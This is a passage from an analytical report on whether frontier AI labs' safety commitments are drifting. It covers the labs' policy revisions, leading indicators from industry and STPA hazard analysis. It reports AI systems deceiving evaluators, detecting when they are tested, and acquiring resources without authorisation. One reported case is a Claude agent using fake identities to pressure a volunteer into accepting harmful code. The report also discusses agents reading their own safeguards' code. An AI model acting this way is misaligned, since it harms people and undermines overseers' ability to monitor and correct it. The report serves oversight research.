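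Anthropic has revised its policy more often and explained more of its reasons. In October 2024, it extended the maximum interval between full evaluations from three months to six. According to Anthropic's log of changes, its latest evaluations had been three days late, and it wanted to avoid rushed, lower-quality work. The reason is sensible, and Anthropic itself disclosed the delay. The change is also what Cook and Rasmussen would expect, since Anthropic loosened the limit after a small breach that did no harm. The same revision also tightened the policy by adding a threshold for models that can speed up AI research.

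In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed a security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Previously, the standard had excluded only the most sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic first applied the standard to a model that same month. It may have changed the standard to match what it could already do, though the timing alone doesn't prove this.

The largest change came with version 3.0 in February 2026. PC Gamer quotes the original duty to pause training, which Anthropic replaced with recommendations for the whole industry and a promise to delay only in certain situations. Anthropic gave three reasons:

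- Tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most quick biology tests, but laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before they ended.
- Governments had been slow to act on AI safety.
- A single company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards. A RAND report found that the highest level of security for model weights was not currently possible.

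Firstpost reports that Anthropic also mentioned "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider.

The difficulty with the tests is real evidence, but it doesn't clearly favour a weaker promise, because a company that cannot tell whether a model is dangerous could also decide to pause whenever it is in doubt. The argument about rivals is a prediction. Anthropic feared that careless developers would set the pace if a careful one stopped, but it acknowledges in its policy that this situation had not yet arisen.

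In return, Anthropic promised regular risk reports, outside review in some cases, and a public roadmap of safety goals. It gave up a control action and gained better feedback, but feedback alone cannot stop a dangerous model. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it met one goal, an automated way to find weaknesses in its biological safeguards, nearly three months early. But Anthropic sets these goals, can change them, and grades its own progress.

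Later versions strengthened the policy in some ways and weakened it in others. One gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust more power over outside reviews. Another specified that the threshold for automated AI research means doubling the pace of AI progress, not doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic considers this a clarification, but a threshold based on productivity would probably have triggered safeguards sooner.

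*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, also by Mowshowitz, reports that many close observers believe Anthropic broke its commitments. The previous version already allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones, so the break was less sudden than it looked. Critics can fairly reply that few readers would have understood that the promise to pause depended on competitors.

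Google DeepMind's revision does worst on the four tests. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, compared versions 2.0 and 3.0. Besides the clause on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe), the company made several other commitments vaguer:

- It replaced a list of what to monitor after release with the general term "post-market monitoring".
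- It dropped a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example of dangerously accelerated AI research.
- It replaced the names of three oversight councils with "appropriate governance function".

In its announcement, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind cited lessons from earlier versions and evolving best practice. It also extended the risks it tracks to include harmful manipulation. But Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the weaker clauses. Google DeepMind may have strengthened its internal rules while simplifying the public ones, but outsiders cannot check that.

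### Measuring risk against rivals

All three companies now have some provision that takes competitors' behaviour into account. Google DeepMind's version 3.0 lets the company consider how much risk a model adds beyond that from competitors' existing models. Under such provisions, the whole industry can become more dangerous without any company breaking a rule.

Suppose that several companies take turns releasing models, and each allows itself 10% more risk than the riskiest model already available. After eight releases, the permitted risk has more than doubled:

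**1.1⁸ ≈ 2.14**

Each company can truthfully say that it added only a little. The numbers are invented, and real clauses are less permissive. OpenAI has promised to keep its safeguards more protective than a rival's even after an adjustment, which would prevent this spiral, but it could still lower them most of the way to the level of its weakest rival.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues that fixed thresholds could put careful developers at a disadvantage if others go ahead with weaker safeguards. This is a good argument for common rules, but without them every company can use it as an excuse to loosen its own thresholds.

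### Scores from a fixed yardstick

If companies and their regulators drift together, an observer needs a fixed standard to measure them against. Stelling and colleagues provide one by scoring 12 companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0% (not mentioned) to 100% (an exemplary commitment).

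Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Google DeepMind scored 20%, and Cohere was last with 8%. The next table compares the median score with that of a hypothetical company that adopted the best existing commitment on each criterion.

| Area | Median | Best of every framework combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
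| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The gap is widest in governance, where other industries have long had risk officers and independent audits that AI companies could copy. Even the best results in risk analysis are low, which may mean that nobody has yet developed adequate methods.

Changes in scores over time are more relevant to drift than low scores, because a low score may only mean that a company never made the commitment. Google DeepMind's revision of its framework lowered its scores for monitoring, defining thresholds, setting a tolerable level of risk, and internal challenge. xAI, which also revised its framework during the study, lost points on outside testing, escalation and information sharing. In February 2025 it had committed to notifying law enforcement immediately in certain cases, but by August it said only that it "may" do so.

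The scoring favours firm wording, so replacing "will" with "may" lowers a company's score even if its practice stays the same. Practice can also fall short while the wording stays firm. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. Scoring also involves judgement, and SaferAI, where Stelling and colleagues worked, had helped to write the framework of G42, which came third. Anthropic's scores cover version 2.2 of its framework, so they do not show how much the February 2026 rewrite would have raised or lowered them.

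### What insiders can add

Employees can see whether a company follows its own rules. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* reported that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Digital Market Reports wrote that David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

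Robinson's testimony deserves particular attention because someone in that job could compare what the company published with what it knew. But "broken" is a judgement, and the testimony would be better evidence of drift if it included dates and decisions, such as a test that OpenAI once required and then began to skip. People who resign in protest are also unlikely to be typical of the staff. If they leave in large numbers, as the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded employees to do in October, those who remain may seem more content even though nothing has improved.

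Wider discontent makes it harder to dismiss the two resignations as isolated complaints. On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. The companies had found some of these models hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

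This is stronger evidence that the models are dangerous than that the companies' practices have slipped. If a company's models become more capable while its safeguards stay the same, the boundary moves closer to the company. The employees' alarm even suggests that Vaughan's normalisation of deviance has not happened among them.

Worry about the future is different from a finding about current practice. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of human extinction within a decade above 10% but judged current models to be low-risk.

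Companies' own warnings raise a similar problem of trust, since a company may benefit from making its product sound powerful. Newton (2026), in *The AI warnings are coming from inside the lab*, calls frontier labs "lousy messengers on AI safety" but thinks ignoring them would be foolish. Readers can better judge the warnings by looking at what the companies have given up.

### Evidence of tightening

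OpenAI shelved its GPT-6.1 Astra model, which it had planned to release in October 2026. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as intended (Reuters, 28 September). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. In this case, a control worked before release, even though OpenAI had an obvious commercial reason to go ahead.

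GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. OpenAI found that it did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. This suggests the company waited for a model at least roughly as well behaved as the last one it had released. However, the new model showed more signs of detecting when OpenAI was testing it, so similar scores may be weaker evidence of good behavior than before.

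OpenAI also tightened its rules for training. In August, it estimated that its expanded monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that it was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company had its strongest models attack its new containment and found several weaknesses this way. By November, OpenAI said stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

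Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations in October, after Claude took unintended actions on real websites. This reduces the danger to outsiders, but Anthropic learns less about its models because the tests are less realistic.

On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it would pause the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Nine months earlier, it had dropped its promise to pause under conditions set in advance. Anyone judging the company by its policy alone would probably not have expected the pause.

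The pause applies only to general release, and Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues for slowing development and for laws that would limit its pace, but still considers stopping it infeasible and undesirable.

### How much evidence makes a trend?

The frameworks show that the three companies loosened important public commitments between April 2025 and February 2026. Competition played an explicit part in all three revisions. This is good evidence of drift in what the companies promise, but three revisions are a small sample. If each revision were equally likely to loosen or tighten the rules overall, and the companies decided independently, all three would loosen them one time in eight:

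**(1/2)³ = 1/8**

The companies also watch one another, so the three revisions are not really independent.

Practice is harder to judge. Most of the tightening came after the Hugging Face incident and other failures became public, and Cook and Rasmussen expect limits to tighten after a well-publicised accident even in an organisation that is drifting. The shelved release and the new monitoring are real improvements, but they are not yet evidence against drift. The resignations do not establish drift either, because they provide no measurement of earlier practice to compare with the present.

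A quiet period would be a better test, because monitoring that costs 20% extra is an obvious target for savings once it has gone a year without finding anything serious. If OpenAI is still paying for it then, and Anthropic is still keeping its tests off the live internet or has an equally safe alternative, that would be much stronger evidence against drift than anything either company did in the months after an incident.

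## How could drift be detected before an accident?

A company that cuts its monitoring during a year without accidents cannot tell from its accident record whether it has cut too far. It needs leading indicators, which are measurements that can reveal weakening control before a loss occurs. Chemical companies and airlines have used them for years.

### Thirteen abnormal start-ups

In March 2005, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people after operators overfilled a distillation tower while restarting it. Federal investigators examined 16 earlier start-ups of the same tower. According to EHS Today, the liquid level had been too high in 13 of them, and the pressure had reached at least double its normal value in eight. BP had not investigated these abnormal start-ups.

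Injury statistics would not have revealed the problem, because they mostly reflect falls, cuts and similar accidents. Keim, testifying for the American Petroleum Institute (API), acknowledged that an excellent injury record is no evidence that a plant controls its chemicals safely. In 2010 the institute published a standard, API's *Recommended Practice 754*, which sorts events into four tiers:

| Tier | What the company counts | Who sees the figures |
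|---|---|---|
| 1 | Leaks with serious consequences | The public |
| 2 | Leaks with lesser consequences | The public |
| 3 | Challenges to safety systems, such as readings outside safe limits | The facility |
| 4 | Lapses in operating discipline and management | The facility |

To set up such indicators, a company first puts someone in charge of them, then decides which hazards to cover and identifies the systems that control each one. SAFTENG's *The UK’s HSE Team and Developing process safety indicators* summarises the guide from Britain's safety regulator that opens with these steps. Staff then count the events in each tier and investigate them.

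AIChE's *Predict Incidents with Process Safety Performance Indicators* explains that small events usually come before large ones, so a rise in lower-tier events may be a warning. But at Texas City, high liquid levels in the tower were already normal during start-ups. An alarm triggered only by an increase in such events might never have sounded, while one with a fixed limit would have sounded at the first bad start-up. The tower's level indicator was also wrongly calibrated. IChemE suggests that BP could have tracked the share of the plant's running time that equipment spent in a failed state.

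### Checks that pilots skipped

Airlines can look for trouble in ordinary flights. FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance* (2004), guidance from the US aviation regulator, describes a voluntary programme that works as follows:

1. Recorders on the aircraft store measurements from every flight.
2. Software on the ground picks out events that cross a set limit, such as a descent faster than 1,000 feet per minute on approach.
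3. A team that includes pilots checks each event, because a harmless manoeuvre can cross a limit too.
4. Analysts group the events by airport, aircraft type or phase of flight and look for trends.
5. The airline corrects the cause and checks that the correction worked.

Combining data from many flights can reveal habits that a single flight would not. In 2011 data from corporate jets, the Flight Safety Foundation found that pilots tended to dip too low just before landing. They crossed the start of the runway at an average height of 36.1 feet, below the target of 50 feet.

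Pilots might not cooperate if managers could use the recordings against them, so the software hides who was flying. Only a gatekeeper, usually a captain chosen by the pilots' association, can identify the crew and ask what happened.

After a Gulfstream business jet crashed at Bedford, Massachusetts, on 31 May 2014, investigators used such data to find that the crew had not done the full routine check of the flight controls on 98% of the aircraft's previous 175 take-offs. All seven people on board died when the crew tried to take off with a lock still holding the controls. The check would have revealed the lock.

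Other crews were also skipping the flight-control check. NBAA's *Business Aviation Compliance With Manufacturer-Required Flight-Control Checks Before Takeoff* (2016) covers 143,756 flights from 2013 to 2015, and crews left out at least part of the check on 17.66% of them. Only about 1% of business aircraft operators had a monitoring programme, and those were probably among the more careful, so the rate across all operators may have been higher.

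The accident had surprisingly little lasting effect on how often crews did the full check. Flights with no check at all fell from an average of 2.80% before the crash to 0.91% in October 2014, but were back at 2.03% by the end of 2015. Cook and Rasmussen would expect such a rebound, although the monthly rate had also varied widely before the crash. The rate of partial checks hardly changed. Flights with either no check or a partial one made up 17.66% of the total up to the final accident report and 17.58% in the three months after it.

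Nobody knows why so many crews skipped the check. Flying attributes the lack of an explanation largely to the anonymity of the data, which also made pilots willing to supply it.

### Starting from assumptions

Collecting more data would not necessarily help. NASA was collecting 600 measurements a month before it lost the shuttle Columbia, and none of them helped predict the loss. In *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators*, Leveson (2015) therefore doubts that one general list of indicators can serve a whole industry, and starts from the assumptions that a particular system's safety depends on.

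Analysts use STPA to find these assumptions and ask whether each one could plausibly fail during the system's lifetime. They don't estimate how likely failure is, because people often dismiss a danger after guessing that it is improbable. For each vulnerable assumption, they write down how to check it, when to check it, and what to do if it no longer holds. Planned changes can also trigger a new analysis, such as when an AI developer moves its agents to a new model.

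Leveson's main example is TCAS, a device that warns pilots of nearby aircraft and tells them to climb or descend. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany, killing 71 people, after one crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction that conflicted with TCAS. The system's safety had rested on three assumptions about people:

| Assumption | State of affairs before the collision |
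|---|---|
| Two controllers are on duty | For some time, only one had been working at night |
| Pilots obey TCAS if the controller contradicts it | Nobody had checked |
| The airline trains its pilots to do so | It had not done so for a long time |

Anyone with the duty roster could have seen that the first assumption no longer held. But Leveson selected these three assumptions after the accident. The TCAS specification contains many others, including a maximum density of air traffic, so the example cannot show that a monitoring programme would have caught the right ones in time.

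### Five measurements for an AI developer

Carlucci and colleagues propose five measurements for AI developers, mainly to detect several safeguards loosening together. They do not set triggers, so the triggers in the table are examples.

| Measurement | Assumption it tests | Who holds the data | Possible trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring coverage | No risky work takes place unobserved | Security and infrastructure teams | Any agent with access to tools runs unmonitored without written approval |
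| Time from alert to intervention | Staff can stop an agent before it does serious harm | Incident response team | Any serious alert takes more than 60 minutes |
| Volume of changes against reviewer capacity | Reviewers have time to understand each change | Engineering managers | Review time keeps falling short of its original level |
| Sampled review quality | Reviewers catch serious faults | A second team that re-examines a random sample | Reviewers missed more than one serious fault in 20 |
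| Number and age of exceptions | Exceptions are rare and temporary | Teams that manage access and restricted environments | Any exception outlives its expiry date |

Measured coverage depends on what the company counts. OpenAI's figure of 99.9%, for example, was for coding traffic. The security team should therefore get a complete list of running agents from the infrastructure team rather than rely on the monitor's own list.

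Exceptions need two figures because either can rise without the other:

**open exceptions = exceptions granted per month × average duration in months**

A company that grants ten exceptions to its safety rules each month and closes each one after a month has about ten open at any time. If it still grants ten a month but leaves each open for six months, it will eventually have about 60 open, yet managers who track only new approvals would see no change.

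Sampling is the most direct test of review, but the sample must be large. If the second team re-examines 100 changes and finds that reviewers missed nothing, the 3/*n* bound still allows a miss in up to about 3% of changes. Sampling also takes time away from ordinary reviews, so a busy company will be tempted to drop it.

### From 30 minutes to under ten

Suppose that reviewers examine 1,000 changes a month and spend 30 minutes on each, or 500 hours in total. The number of changes then grows by 10% a month, while the reviewers' hours stay fixed. After *t* months, the time for each change is:

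**30 ÷ 1.1ᵗ minutes**

After a year, a review takes 9.6 minutes, although no manager decided to shorten reviews. How early the company notices the change depends on its alarm rule.

A threshold rule sounds when the average falls below a set level, here 15 minutes. A cumulative-sum rule adds up smaller shortfalls. Each month it takes the gap between the actual time and the original 30 minutes, subtracts an allowance of three minutes for ordinary variation, and adds the rest to a running total, which cannot fall below zero:

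**new total = max(0, old total + 30 − this month's minutes − 3)**

In this example, the rule sounds when the total passes 10.

| Month | Changes | Minutes per change | Running total | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,100 | 27.3 | 0 | None |
| 2 | 1,210 | 24.8 | 2.2 | None |
| 3 | 1,331 | 22.5 | 6.7 | None |
| 4 | 1,464 | 20.5 | 13.2 | Cumulative sum |
| 8 | 2,144 | 14.0 | 56.2 | Both |
| 12 | 3,138 | 9.6 | 119.9 | Both |

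Restoring 30-minute reviews would take 232 extra hours a month at the first alarm, in month 4, and 572 at the second, in month 8.

Raising the threshold to 21 minutes would also trigger an alarm in month 4, but so would a single bad month, for instance if holidays cut reviews to 19 minutes. The cumulative total would reach only 8 in that month, then shrink as reviews recovered. The cumulative rule has an even greater advantage when drift is slow. If changes grew by 2% a month, it would trigger an alarm in month 12, and the 15-minute threshold would trigger one in month 36.

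The rule works only if the company keeps the original 30 minutes as its standard. If it compared each month with the month before, the drop would never exceed 2.7 minutes, which is within the allowance, so the alarm would never sound. Dekker has the same worry about regulators who compare this year with last year.

Reviews can get shorter without getting worse if changes become smaller or reviewers get better tools. The company could decide in advance that, after an alarm, it will accept only as many changes as its staff can review for 30 minutes each, until sampled reviews show that less time is enough. In month 4 that would hold back 464 changes, so managers would have a strong reason to dispute the alarm.

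### A name, a date, a number and a tested stop

An alarm helps only if someone is required to respond to it. An audit of the Bhopal plant two years before the disaster found most of the practices that later led directly to it, but the company never made sure that anyone corrected them.

Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, published in October, concentrate on the people who would have to act. By their definition, control means that a person can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, stop the system and reverse it, and has something to lose by failing to do so. For decisions that nobody can reverse, the person must be able to step in beforehand. A developer that claims to have such control should publish four things:

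- *A name.* One identifiable person owns the decision, so a committee or job title is not enough.
- *A date.* The arrangement came into force, or will do so, on a stated day.
- *A number.* Outsiders can measure something, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge.
- *A tested stop.* Someone has used the power to stop, or tested it in front of independent observers. If neither has happened, the developer should admit it.

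OpenAI's 35-second stop supplies a number, but the company has not published the name of one person who answers for pausing a suspicious run.

Rosenbacke and colleagues warn against treating the number of stops as a score, since many stops may mean either that supervisors are alert or that earlier controls are weak. They think the number of decisions changed after a challenge is more informative.

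They also want each developer to publish two durations for every new generation of models. The first is the time from the start of training until the model is ready for release. The second is the time an independent team with full access needs to complete a review whose contents it fixed beforehand.

Suppose a new model generation is ready every three months and one team takes four months to review each. The first review ends four months after its model is ready, the second five months after, and the fourth seven months after. Rosenbacke and colleagues call such a backlog of unresolved questions "review debt". The backlog does not prove that development must slow down, because more reviewers could clear it. Finishing reviews on time does not prove safety either, since the team can still be wrong. The developer should therefore state in advance which checks it must complete before it takes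 the next step.

In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI took about two months to understand the warning signs from May. A developer could record this delay for every serious warning to see whether it was getting longer.

These proposals rest on governance theory and on 50 older mechanisms, from juries to product recalls, and no developer has tried the full set. Three authors disclose that they also work on tools for reviewing decisions in this way. Still, a developer could publish a name and a date next week with little effort, and refusing to do so would be informative.

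### What outsiders can see

Two other studies from 2026 cover signs of lost control in AI systems. One, by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), distinguishes indicators (behaviours that would be worrying if anyone saw them) from indications (documented cases). Its scale runs from Level 0 (normal operation) to Level 5 (means of control fundamentally compromised).

In August, IST placed incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models at Level 2, because they had affected real systems and each involved agents acquiring resources without authorisation. In one, during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, a Claude agent used fake identities to pressure a volunteer to accept harmful code, but the volunteer refused.

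IST found that all the incidents shared three conditions: some safety classifiers were off, nobody was monitoring the agents in real time, and there was a route to the internet. A developer can check for that combination before a test begins, which makes it a more useful warning than a level assigned after an incident. Outsiders usually can't check for these conditions, and they learned of the incidents largely because the organisations involved published them.

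Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, examined what people could find without such cooperation. They interviewed 14 experts in fields such as cybersecurity and public-source investigation, and rated 12 kinds of trace. These six show the range:

| Trace | Feasibility | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations, shared by users, in which an AI deceives or disobeys | High | High |
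| Far more work or skill than the task requires | High | High |
| Network traffic to the few companies that run frontier models | Medium | High |
| Unexpected connections or copies on other computers | Low, or high with a regulator's access | High |
| Procurement records, budgets and regulatory filings | High | Medium |
| Activity at a pace no human could keep up | Medium | Low, because it is easy to imitate |

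Published conversations are the most practical starting point. The Loss of Control Observatory, run by a British think tank, has used them to document hundreds of incidents. But published conversations overrepresent behaviour that users notice and find worth sharing, so a rise in recorded incidents may only mean that more people are posting.

Bollinger and colleagues maintain that outsiders can use their main methods without help from AI developers or intelligence agencies, but they rate detecting unexpected connections as highly feasible only with a regulator's access. They accept that public sources do not allow anyone to detect a loss of control in real time or with high confidence, and that agents on private computers leave fewer traces. They had not tested their framework on a confirmed case.

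Drift inside a company is even harder for outsiders to detect. If reviews shrink from 30 minutes to ten, the change won't show up in network traffic or in the conversations users post. Procurement records might show that a company is buying more computing power, but not whether it has hired enough reviewers. Outsiders need the developer's own data for the five measurements.

### Two audiences for the same data

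Publishing everything would create a security problem, because a list of unmonitored systems would help an attacker and could also help a misbehaving agent. OpenAI has acknowledged that its internal coding agents can read the documentation and code of their own safeguards.

Carlucci and colleagues propose two tiers of disclosure. The public would get combined or redacted figures, while a designated auditor, such as a government AI institute or a contracted firm, would see the full data in confidence. The five measurements could be divided like this:

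| Measurement | For the public | For the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring coverage | Share of all agent activity, with a definition of "all" | Which activities escape monitoring |
| Time from alert to intervention | Typical time and share of late responses | A log of every serious alert |
| Volume against capacity | Minutes per change since a fixed starting date | Figures for each team and type of code |
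| Sampled review quality | Share of serious faults missed | The faults and who reviewed them |
| Exceptions | Number open and average age | What each one permits and who approved it |

Two other industries also divide their data, but neither model fits AI exactly. Under the API standard, companies publish leaks but keep early warnings inside the facility, which would be the wrong way round for detecting drift. Aviation comes closer, because airlines brief the regulator's inspector on trends every quarter, according to FAA's *Supporting Statement A*. FAA's order *Designation of Flight Operational Quality Assurance Information as Protected from Public Disclosure* (2022) keeps what the regulator receives confidential. Airlines with an approved programme are also protected from the regulator using the data to punish them. That encourages honesty, but the public has to trust the inspector to act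 on bad news.

Staff can game any of these figures once their managers care about them. They could leave a change open on the screen for 30 minutes, close an old exception and reopen it as a new one, or reclassify a serious alert as a minor one. Managers can also change the limit. When the plant at Bhopal turned off its refrigeration, it raised the alarm's temperature threshold, so the alarm could no longer give early warning.

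Rosenbacke and colleagues expect developers to game their two clocks "from the day they matter". They want an independent supervisor to keep the raw logs, audit a sample of decisions and publish any change in the counting rules. The same precautions would suit the five measurements. An auditor with the logs could see that an exception had reopened an hour after it closed, and could compare long review times with the faults reviewers missed. Each of these tricks would make the public figures alone look better, which is a strong reason for the second tier.

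The auditor would also need data more often than an airline inspector does. In the review example, the time spent reviewing each change falls by a quarter every three months. With quarterly briefings, the auditor would not learn of an alarm in month 4 until month 6, when reviews would be down to 17 minutes. Giving the auditor monthly figures would avoid most of that delay, and the public summary could be quarterly.

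## How far can these methods be trusted for frontier AI?

An auditor can check a developer's figures, but the figures are useful only if the hazard analysis behind them identified the right hazards. Most of the evidence on how well STPA and similar methods do this comes from chemical plants, software companies and research on workplace safety.

### A fertiliser plant analysed twice

Leveson considers a 2022 study of a fertiliser plant the most scientific comparison of STPA with HAZOP (Hazard and Operability Study), the usual method in the process industry. In a HAZOP, a team works through a design and asks what would happen if, say, a flow or pressure differed from its intended value.

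A qualified team had done a HAZOP of the plant's carbon dioxide removal system before the plant opened, and had listed 436 actions. The plant later had a hydrogen fire, partly because a valve supplying seal gas did not close when a reactor shut down automatically. The team had not identified that the valve needed to close.

A second team then applied STPA to the same system. It did not know about the fire and could use only information from before the plant started up. It was less than half the size of the HAZOP team, took less than half the time and knew the plant less well. Both teams found physical problems such as blocked valves, but only the STPA team anticipated the causes of the fire. The HAZOP team had also paid too little attention to missing feedback, conflicting commands from different controllers, and operators' mistaken beliefs about the automation.

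This is an impressive result from one plant, but the design favoured STPA. The researchers chose a plant where a HAZOP had already missed the cause of an accident, so HAZOP could not do better than STPA on that point. A fairer comparison would include plants where an STPA was done first and missed something. John Thomas, who helped develop STPA, also co-wrote the study. Leveson lists what the HAZOP missed, but not what the STPA may have missed.

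Leveson admits that very few scientific comparisons exist and that most have weaknesses. Some of these weaknesses put STPA at a disadvantage, because researchers have often compared experienced HAZOP teams with STPA beginners or used very simple systems.

Much of Leveson's case for the control view rests on individual accidents, such as the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Everyone there believed that ethylbenzene, which operators used to warm the reactors, could not react with the catalyst. Tests had shown this for the original catalyst, but nobody had repeated them as its composition changed over the years. During a restart the two reacted and the pressure rose. The protective equipment, working as designed, automatically closed the gas outlet to keep liquid out of the flare, and a reactor exploded.

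Moerdijk is good evidence that looking for broken parts is not enough. It is weaker evidence for STPA, because analysts who shared the false belief could have drawn an accurate control structure and still left out the reaction. STPA would have helped if it had led someone to write the belief down and retest it whenever the catalyst changed. An AI developer's analysts could be just as wrong about what a new model can do.

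### Finding hazards and preventing accidents

Google has used STPA on its software since at least 2021. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* cites a published pilot in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found several defects. According to the pilot's published estimate, the same analysis, done earlier, "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". If that is right, the analysis is a very good use of engineers' time, but it is easier to connect a defect to a past incident than to predict the incident.

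Google's engineers describe one outage in a December 2024 article for USENIX, a computing association. One of the company's programs cuts the computing quota of any service that consistently uses less than its share. In 2021 the program received a usage figure for a critical service that was far too low, and it scheduled a cut. Google had built in a delay of several weeks so that someone could step in, but nothing alerted anyone to the pending cut. The program then reduced the quota as designed and caused a significant outage. Google's engineers had paid much more attention to how the program adjusted quotas than to the information it received, which they would have had to examine under STPA.

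The article reports that later analyses took engineer-weeks each and uncovered hundreds of scenarios, which Google could address before they caused an outage. *Mapping a Better Future with STPA* (Klein, 2025) goes further and claims that using STPA at the design stage has prevented major incidents. Neither source gives outage rates from before and after Google adopted the method, and some of the scenarios might never have happened anyway.

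Finding a hazard is only the first of three steps:

**share of accidents prevented = share of causes found × share of those fixed × share of fixes that work**

Suppose analysts find 80% of the causes of a company's accidents, the company fixes half of those, and 70% of the fixes work. The company then prevents 28% of its accidents. Finding 95% of the causes would raise this to 33%, while fixing 90% of the original 80% would raise it to 50%. Audits at BP's Texas City refinery had identified serious risks before the 2005 explosion, but the company had not acted on them, so a better hazard analysis might have changed very little.

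Companies also have to persuade their staff to do the work. Holthaus reports in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* that only about half of those who registered for a three-day STPA workshop attended. Those who came enjoyed it, but most did not analyse their own systems afterwards. Google has since tried shorter tutorials and recorded lessons with homework. AI developers, whose engineers are also short of time, should expect the same difficulty.

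### Would another analyst find the same hazards?

Researchers have mostly asked whether people find such methods usable and the results useful. Fewer studies test reliability, often by checking whether an analyst who repeats an analysis gets the same result. These studies also test validity by comparing the results with a benchmark, usually an expert's analysis.

To see how the scoring works, suppose there are 100 possible hazards and the expert counts 40 of them as real. An analyst lists 30, of which 24 are on the expert's list. The hit rate is 24 out of 40, or 60%. The false alarm rate is 6 out of the 60 that the expert rejected, or 10%. The Matthews correlation coefficient combines both kinds of error in one number, which is 1 for perfect agreement and around 0 for guessing:

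**(24 × 54 − 6 × 16) ÷ √(30 × 40 × 60 × 70) ≈ 0.53**

Here 54 is the number of hazards that both the analyst and the expert rejected, and 16 is the number that the analyst missed.

In *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods*, Hulme, Stanton and colleagues compared three accident investigation methods, AcciMap, CAST and the newer AcciNet, and found no meaningful difference in how consistently analysts repeated their own work. In a companion study, *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose*, Hulme, Stanton and Walker compared results from the same methods with an expert analysis. Agreement was moderate for all three, which the researchers judged unsatisfactory.

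STPA has a mixed record in such tests. In one comparison with two other systems methods, it listed the most risks, but all three methods had only weak to moderate reliability and validity. McCormack and Read report a better result in *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks*. Four analysts each applied a different method, including STPA and FRAM, to the same hypothetical workplace. STPA had the highest hit rate, the highest Matthews coefficient and the second-lowest false alarm rate. But because only one analyst used each method, STPA's better scores may reflect that analyst's skill.

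These problems also affect methods that are not based on systems thinking. Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, note that earlier research found low reliability in some of the methods that healthcare organisations use.

Combining several people's work seems to help. In *Network hazard Analysis and Risk Management Systems risk assessment validation*, a test of a method called Net-HARMS, individual participants did poorly against an expert analysis, but their pooled results were significantly better. The arithmetic makes this plausible. If each of three analysts finds 40% of the hazards, and what one finds is independent of what the others find, together they find 78%:

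**1 − 0.6³ ≈ 0.78**

Pooling analysts' findings helps less if they all overlook the same things, and it also adds up their false alarms. It would still be sensible for an AI developer to have two teams analyse the same deployment separately and then compare their findings. The study of the Dutch city's welfare algorithm used a similar approach, merging six people's drafts of its control structure.

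A benchmark from an expert is also limited by what the expert knows. Experts on chemical plants can draw on decades of accidents, but nobody has comparable experience of frontier AI, so high agreement between analysts might mean only that they share the same misunderstanding.

### Fifty-seven zeros

*Quality Control for Real-World STPA* (Thomas and Young, 2026) describes a government-funded STPA of an important information system. Talented engineers spent years on it but did not produce what their sponsor expected. Auditors scored the project against an industry standard for STPA. Of the 70 items, two did not apply, 57 scored 0 (not addressed), ten scored 1, one scored 2, and none scored the maximum of 3. The project earned 12 of a possible 204 points, or about 6%.

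The auditors blamed poor execution. The team had no experienced facilitator, no formal training and no plan for the analysis. It used STPA's vocabulary but skipped most of the required activities. In the team's defence, the standard came out only in March 2025.

Like Thomas, William Young has a stake in STPA, because he created a version of it for security. Both recommend training and expert facilitators, so they are not neutral judges of whether the method or the team was at fault. If every failure is blamed on the people using STPA, no result could count against the method. The written standard partly solves this problem, because a project that met it and still produced nothing useful would be evidence against STPA.

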